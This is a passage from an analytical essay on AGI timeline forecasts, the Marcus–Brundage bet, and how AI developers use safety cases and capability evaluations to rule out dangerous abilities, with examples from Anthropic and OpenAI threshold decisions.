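Benson-Tilsen's own conclusion also needs an extra premise, that the ideas AI still lacks are very large, the kind most researchers never have in their lives. He argues that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, that such ideas don't appear by accident, just as scrap steel doesn't fall into the shape of a bridge, and that we have no strong evidence that we already have most of them. He concludes that we should be fairly uncertain about the date and spread our probability over a long period. Demski objected that bridges become much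 more likely once engineers are trying to build them. An even spread over a century would also give about 5% to the years up to the end of 2030, while Benson-Tilsen's own figure was 0.5 to 1%. He needs the extra premise to get that low, and he bases it on the history of ideas in general, which is weak evidence of how many such ideas AI still needs.

As a rough calculation, suppose AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2030 if nothing important is missing and a 15% chance if something is. Someone who says 60% overall must be 60% sure that nothing is missing. Someone who says 1% must be about 99% sure that something is missing and nearly certain that nobody will find it in time. Neither has the evidence, but the person who says 1% needs much more of it.

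Some company leaders have sounded more confident than Demski. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI, which is close to saying outright that known methods are enough. Amodei, quoted in *The case for AGI by 2030*, expected AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Benson-Tilsen's question applies more strongly to them, since near-certainty leaves very little room for a missing ingredient. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another company, disagrees with them and says the field has gone from an age of scaling back to an age of research.

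### What would justify a figure below 0.1%?

Some sceptics put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%. If the yearly chance stayed constant, the average wait would be about 7,000 years. Nobody expects it to stay constant for that long, but the figure illustrates how strong the claim is.

One could try to reach such a figure by multiplying the chances of solving separate problems, but this assumes that the problems are independent, which is doubtful here too. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* names six problems that researchers must solve before AGI: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. If each had a 32% chance of being solved by 2032, and the six were independent, the chance of solving them all would be about 0.1%. If one advance brought better generalisation, data efficiency and reliability together,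 there would be only four independent problems and the chance would rise to about 1%. The post says that the time needed is hard to predict, which is sensible but does not support a figure as low as 0.1%.

Doubt about one's own reasoning also limits how low a probability one can give AGI. Someone who is 95% sure that their case against AGI is sound, and who would give AGI a 10% chance if it were not, must give it at least 0.5% overall. With the same 10%, they would have to be more than 99% sure of the case to go below 0.1%. A track record could justify a forecast that low, but it would take about 3,000 similar forecasts without a single failure to establish, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 0.1%.

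A physical limit would be better evidence. If AGI needed vastly more computing power than anyone could build by 2032, a tiny probability of AGI by then would be reasonable. But estimates of how much computing the human brain does differ by many orders of magnitude, and an AI might need more or less than a brain does. Recent progress also makes such a low probability harder to justify. When OpenAI released the first GPT in June 2018, it wrote at roughly an elementary-school level, by Demski's estimate. Seven years later, language models reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad.

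### Predictions with dates

Both sides have made predictions that we can check, or nearly check. *A Bear Case* makes many, and says that AI solving mathematics might invalidate the rest. Marcus's *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* predicts no AGI in 2026 or 2027. On the other side, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's forecast of AI that exceeds the most capable people and can work alone for weeks, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a forecast about very large programming tasks. *2025 in AI predictions* grades some predictions whose deadlines have passed.

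| Who | Prediction | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis | Longer chains of thought will probably not "solve" mathematics | Looks wrong, though "solve" is vague |
| Ruthenis | Reinforcement learning will not carry over much to tasks that are hard to check | Open |
| Benson-Tilsen | Models probably won't invent many interesting mathematical concepts in the next few years | Holding, but has no exact deadline |
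| Marcus | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Holding, with a year to go |
| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, in Transformer | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Depends on the meaning of "satisfying" |
| Anthropic, in Redwood Research | AI better than the most capable people by early 2027 | Not yet met, with a few months left |
| Redwood Research | By the end of 2026, AI will do easily checked software tasks that take people years or decades, half the time | Not established; METR's 27 hours is far lower, but its tasks differ |
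| Aidan McLau, in *2025 in AI predictions* | 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium problem in 2025 | Wrong; AI first solved one in September 2026 |

Ruthenis deserves credit for naming the exception in advance. The other predictions may still be right, but they now need new support. McLau got the year and the model wrong, but was closer to what happened than anyone who thought such a proof was decades away.

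A forecast can also be useful when its authors check it against events. Demski's short timelines owed a lot to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, its authors estimated in February 2026 that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, events set at the end of 2027 would happen in the middle of 2029. The State of AI Report's newest forecast is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the forecast doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to score it fairly.

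### The Marcus–Brundage bet

In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong about*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk to bet on his prediction of AGI by 2029. Marcus had listed five things he said AI would not be able to do in 2029, and he would lose the bet if it could do at least three (The Next Web, 2022). Musk didn't accept, but in December 2024 Marcus made a similar bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI.

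Marcus and Brundage chose ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, at reasonable cost and without a completely separate system for each. The tasks are following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies, quickly learning almost any new video game, writing legal briefs without invented cases, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, writing a Pulitzer-quality book, writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, making a Nobel-quality discovery, and translating written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

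Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if he loses. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he is at least 91% sure of winning, but Marcus should accept even if he thinks he has only a 10% chance. So the bet tests Brundage's confidence and shows very little about Marcus's, as they warn in their announcement.

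The judges won't rule until after the end of 2027. By Marcus's count, no system had done more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and perhaps none had done any. The game and proof tasks look much more achievable after this year's results. But even if AI manages those and all the other everyday and professional tasks, it will have done only seven, and Brundage will still need a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may not count as the discovery, because the task asks for a paradigm-shifting scientific discovery with little or no human involvement and Alpöge guided the approach, though the judges have broad discretion.

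The bet's terms allow any method, so the result won't show whether the methods of 2024 were enough. A winning system might well combine a language model with a symbolic proof checker such as Lean. Marcus would then lose the bet, but the result would lend some support to his argument about hybrids.

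## How do developers and evaluators rule out a capability in practice?

Marcus and Brundage can wait until 2028 to find out what AI could not do by the end of 2027. A company has to decide what its model cannot do before releasing it, because the safeguards the model needs depend partly on that. If the model can't give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the company can leave out filters that would also block some harmless questions about biology.

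Testing the model on its own is not enough, because customers will connect it to tools, write better prompts for it and sometimes train it further. The developer therefore needs a narrow insufficiency claim, that this model will not be able to do X even when combined with whatever people add to it while it is in use. This is easier to defend than a claim about all existing methods, because the starting model is fixed and the claim usually covers a short period, but it still includes combinations that nobody has tested.

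### The inability argument

Developers can set out such a claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and says engineers should maintain the document until they retire the system. The simplest safety case for AI makes what *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls an inability argument, that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

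A detailed template for cyberattacks comes from Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. It works roughly like this:

1. List the easiest dangerous scenarios, each with an attacker, a type of attack and a target. If the model can't help with these, it probably can't help with harder ones.
2. Choose test tasks that stand in for each scenario. For finding and exploiting software flaws, they suggest "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to get at a string hidden in a practice system.
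3. Set a pass mark by testing people. The model is too capable if it lifts a technical person without security skills to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity.
4. Test the model, and argue that its score is close to the best it could achieve.

The stand-in tasks are a weak point, because the argument holds only if a model that fails them would also fail at the real task. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which the model has to invent new prediction methods for computational biology. OpenAI uses it as a stand-in for the scientific creativity that might enable dangerous research. A model could do badly on this test and still be very helpful to someone following published work.

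The last step depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The most demanding standard in the template requires evaluators to try many prompts, give the model tools and agent software, and fine-tune it (train it a little more) on relevant examples. They should continue until no failures look accidental and further effort brings little improvement. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's measured performance and the best it is capable of.

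Diminishing returns may only mean that the evaluators have run out of ideas. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that some people keep their improvements secret, and that a government might have better training data than any evaluator. They propose that developers leave a margin by setting the maximum acceptable score low enough that a moderate improvement after release would not make the model dangerous.

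Because nobody can list the scenarios for new kinds of attack, the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the model offline, rather than on proof of inability. This won't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't recall the copies. The template also assumes, without evidence, that it has identified all the main reasons a test might understate a model's ability.

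### How much do later additions help?

The right margin depends on how much people can improve a finished model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews published results on five ways to do this: tools, prompting methods, software that organises the model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data.

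Ten extra points on a mathematics test can't be compared directly with ten on a test of general knowledge, so they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computing *C* reaches some score with the addition, and a model without it would need *C*′ to reach the same score, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computing as the original training. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 20. That estimate may be somewhat high, because the definition assumes that both models make the best use of their computing.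 By later standards GPT-3 was trained on too little text for its size, so a better-trained model could probably have matched it with less computing.

Most of the additions surveyed had gains above 5, which means they improved performance more than training with five times the compute would have. Many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so far more people can afford to improve a model than to build one. Training on specialised data gave Minerva a gain of more than 67 on mathematics tests, but only about 5 on broader science tests. Adding majority voting raised the gain on two mathematics tests to more than 2,000. A developer therefore can't predict the gain on a particular task from the average.

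Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. They say it is unclear how much several additions can achieve together. Their figures describe models from before 2024, but additions still matter a great deal. For example, OpenAI's memory management made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that reasoning models leave more room for such gains, because developers can often improve them just by using more computing power on each answer.

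### A model that scores 40%

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, and its developer believes 70% would indicate danger. Whether the 30-point gap is wide enough depends on what people later add to the model and how quickly scores on this test rise with training compute. In the table, each tenfold increase in training compute raises the score by either 10 or 20 points.

| Later addition | Score at 10 points per tenfold | Score at 20 points per tenfold |
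|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Gain of 5 | 47% | 54% |
| Gain of 20 | 53% | 66% |
| Two gains of 20 that multiply to 400 | 66% | 92% |

The developer can rule out the danger even with both additions if scores rise slowly. If scores rise quickly, either addition alone leaves the model just below 70%, but the two together take it far above, and a developer who tested the additions one at a time would miss this. The two gains might also overlap and total much less than 400, in which case the model could stay below 70%.

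The verdict also holds for a limited time, because outside improvements can raise the model's score. Suppose the model scored 30 points below the threshold, but a better set-up would already have found 10 of those points. If outside improvements add 2 points a month, the model will reach the threshold in ten months. At 5 points a month, it will take four months. If the evaluators missed 25 points instead of 10, it will take one month at the faster rate.

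Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so it makes more sense to treat the later gain as uncertain. If the total gain over a year follows a bell curve with an average of 15 points and a standard deviation of 10, a model that scores 40% now has about a 7% chance of gaining more than 30 points and crossing the assumed danger line of 70%. A developer who wants to be 95% sure that the model will stay below that line would need a score of 38.5% or less, so this model narrowly fails. If the test had only 50 tasks, the measured 40% could easily be off by 7 points, which raises the chance of crossing the line to about 11%. If the real danger line is 60%, the chance is 31% even with a perfectly measured score.

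Under the same assumptions, a developer might reasonably release the model through its own website, where it can retest the model every few months and add safeguards if the score rises. Publishing the weights would require a margin that covers improvements for as long as anyone uses the model, and 30 points may be far too few.

### When a company cannot rule something out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having established that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy at the time required these safeguards both for models that had reached a capability threshold and for models it had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain chemical,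 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) concludes of Claude Opus 4 that "we could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside it, improved only modestly and stayed under the weaker safeguards. Anthropic kept evaluating Opus 4 after release and said it might withdraw the extra protections if they proved unnecessary.

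Anthropic did rule out that Opus 4 needed the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company had never publicly defined ASL-4, although it had promised in 2023 to do so before reaching ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. That may answer the charge of a broken promise, but without a public definition of ASL-4, outsiders still couldn't check Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4 didn't need it.

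OpenAI had a similar problem in August 2026 with its then-unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity, Critical, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI tested Astra for a few days, after which *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and continued testing.

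OpenAI reached a firm verdict 25 days later. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 that had become public more recently. On the new test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke into a well-defended browser and operating system.

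These are demonstrations, which are much stronger evidence of ability than a low score is of inability. One success proves that a model can do something, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better set-up. Deciding whether the definition is met still takes some judgement, because it requires success against "many" systems and the announcement describes only a few.

A developer can reach different verdicts on models released on the same day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below High.

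### A capability that a company did rule out

By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, concludes that the model does not cross a threshold called CB-2. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic holds its conclusion "with some uncertainty" and applied extra biological safeguards anyway.

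Much of the evidence came from experts who worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. Nobody gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Reviewers found that it judged strategy poorly, made mistakes that only an expert would catch, and rarely produced new ideas.

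Another exercise is harder to reconcile with the verdict. Five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, spent 16 hours designing a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases and three did not, yet the graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others'. If the model can make up for missing expertise in plant diseases, it might do so in other fields too. Anthropic replies that the specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed technical problems the model had missed. That explanation is reasonable but rests on very few teams.

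Anthropic had published numerical marks for the lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns known weapons. On two long virology tasks the mark was 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic treats the model as having crossed CB-1, although it says it is hard to be fully confident.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but finds the evidence thin. The verdict may depend on fewer than ten experts, and Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities. The review also suspects that a task on designing RNA sequences understated what the model can do, because the model was limited to a million tokens while people had two or three hours. It estimates that the people had 2 to 10 times the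 resources. Its own prices imply 6 to 15 times, since a million tokens cost $50 and two or three hours of a specialist's time costs $300 to $750, though this leaves out the cost of the model's graphics processor. The review sensibly recommends giving the model a larger budget and publishing how the score changes.

Two months later Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2. In a new team exercise, no plan had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for plans made with Claude Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with this verdict too, but asks what score would have led to the opposite conclusion. It is also unclear whether an estimate of 30 days would have changed the verdict.

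Mowshowitz rejects a different conclusion in the same document, that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. One reason Anthropic gave for this conclusion about Mythos 5.1 was that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. METR's later estimate was just short of a doubling, but its range extended well above twofold, so it doesn't rule out a doubling.

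### Are the margins just guesses?

Safety margins for later improvements are largely guesses. One developer's framework mentions a "safety buffer" for such improvements, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores this part of the framework at only 25% because it doesn't properly explain which improvements the buffer covers or how the company chose its size. Past gains are a poor guide because they range from about 5 to over 2,000. Still, critics can at least dispute a stated margin. Leaving it out is also a guess, because it assumes that nobody will improve the model at all, which is almost certainly wrong.

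Evaluators may also be too cautious or not cautious enough, and it is often hard to tell which. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), tests for chemical and biological risks mostly examine single tools, while a real project might combine several AI systems, so the tests could underestimate or overestimate the risk. Goemans and colleagues warn that a company under commercial pressure might choose tasks that its model does badly on. Excessive caution also has drawbacks. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the public version of Mythos 5.1, and accepts that its cybersecurity filters will therefore block some harmless work.

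People also misread "cannot rule out" as "probably can". A developer who insists on 95% confidence will use the same words for a model with a 6% chance of having the capability and for one with a 90% chance. If the average chance among such models is 20%, four out of five of them don't have it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes the dangers seriously, also says that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous ability exists. Astra did turn out to have the capability that OpenAI could not rule out in August, but only the later tests showed this.

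For the same reason, the phrase works better as a rule for choosing safeguards than as a forecast. If unnecessary filters are a nuisance and a missed capability could be a catastrophe, a company can sensibly act on a 6% chance. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has put less weight on a yes-or-no verdict about each threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. That fits the uncertainty better, but outsiders now have a harder time saying that the company got a particular verdict wrong.

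Developers could set their margins with less guesswork by retesting old models. If a company retested its 2025 models with the tools and prompting methods of 2026 and published how many points each gained, the next margin could start from a measured gain on the same kind of task.
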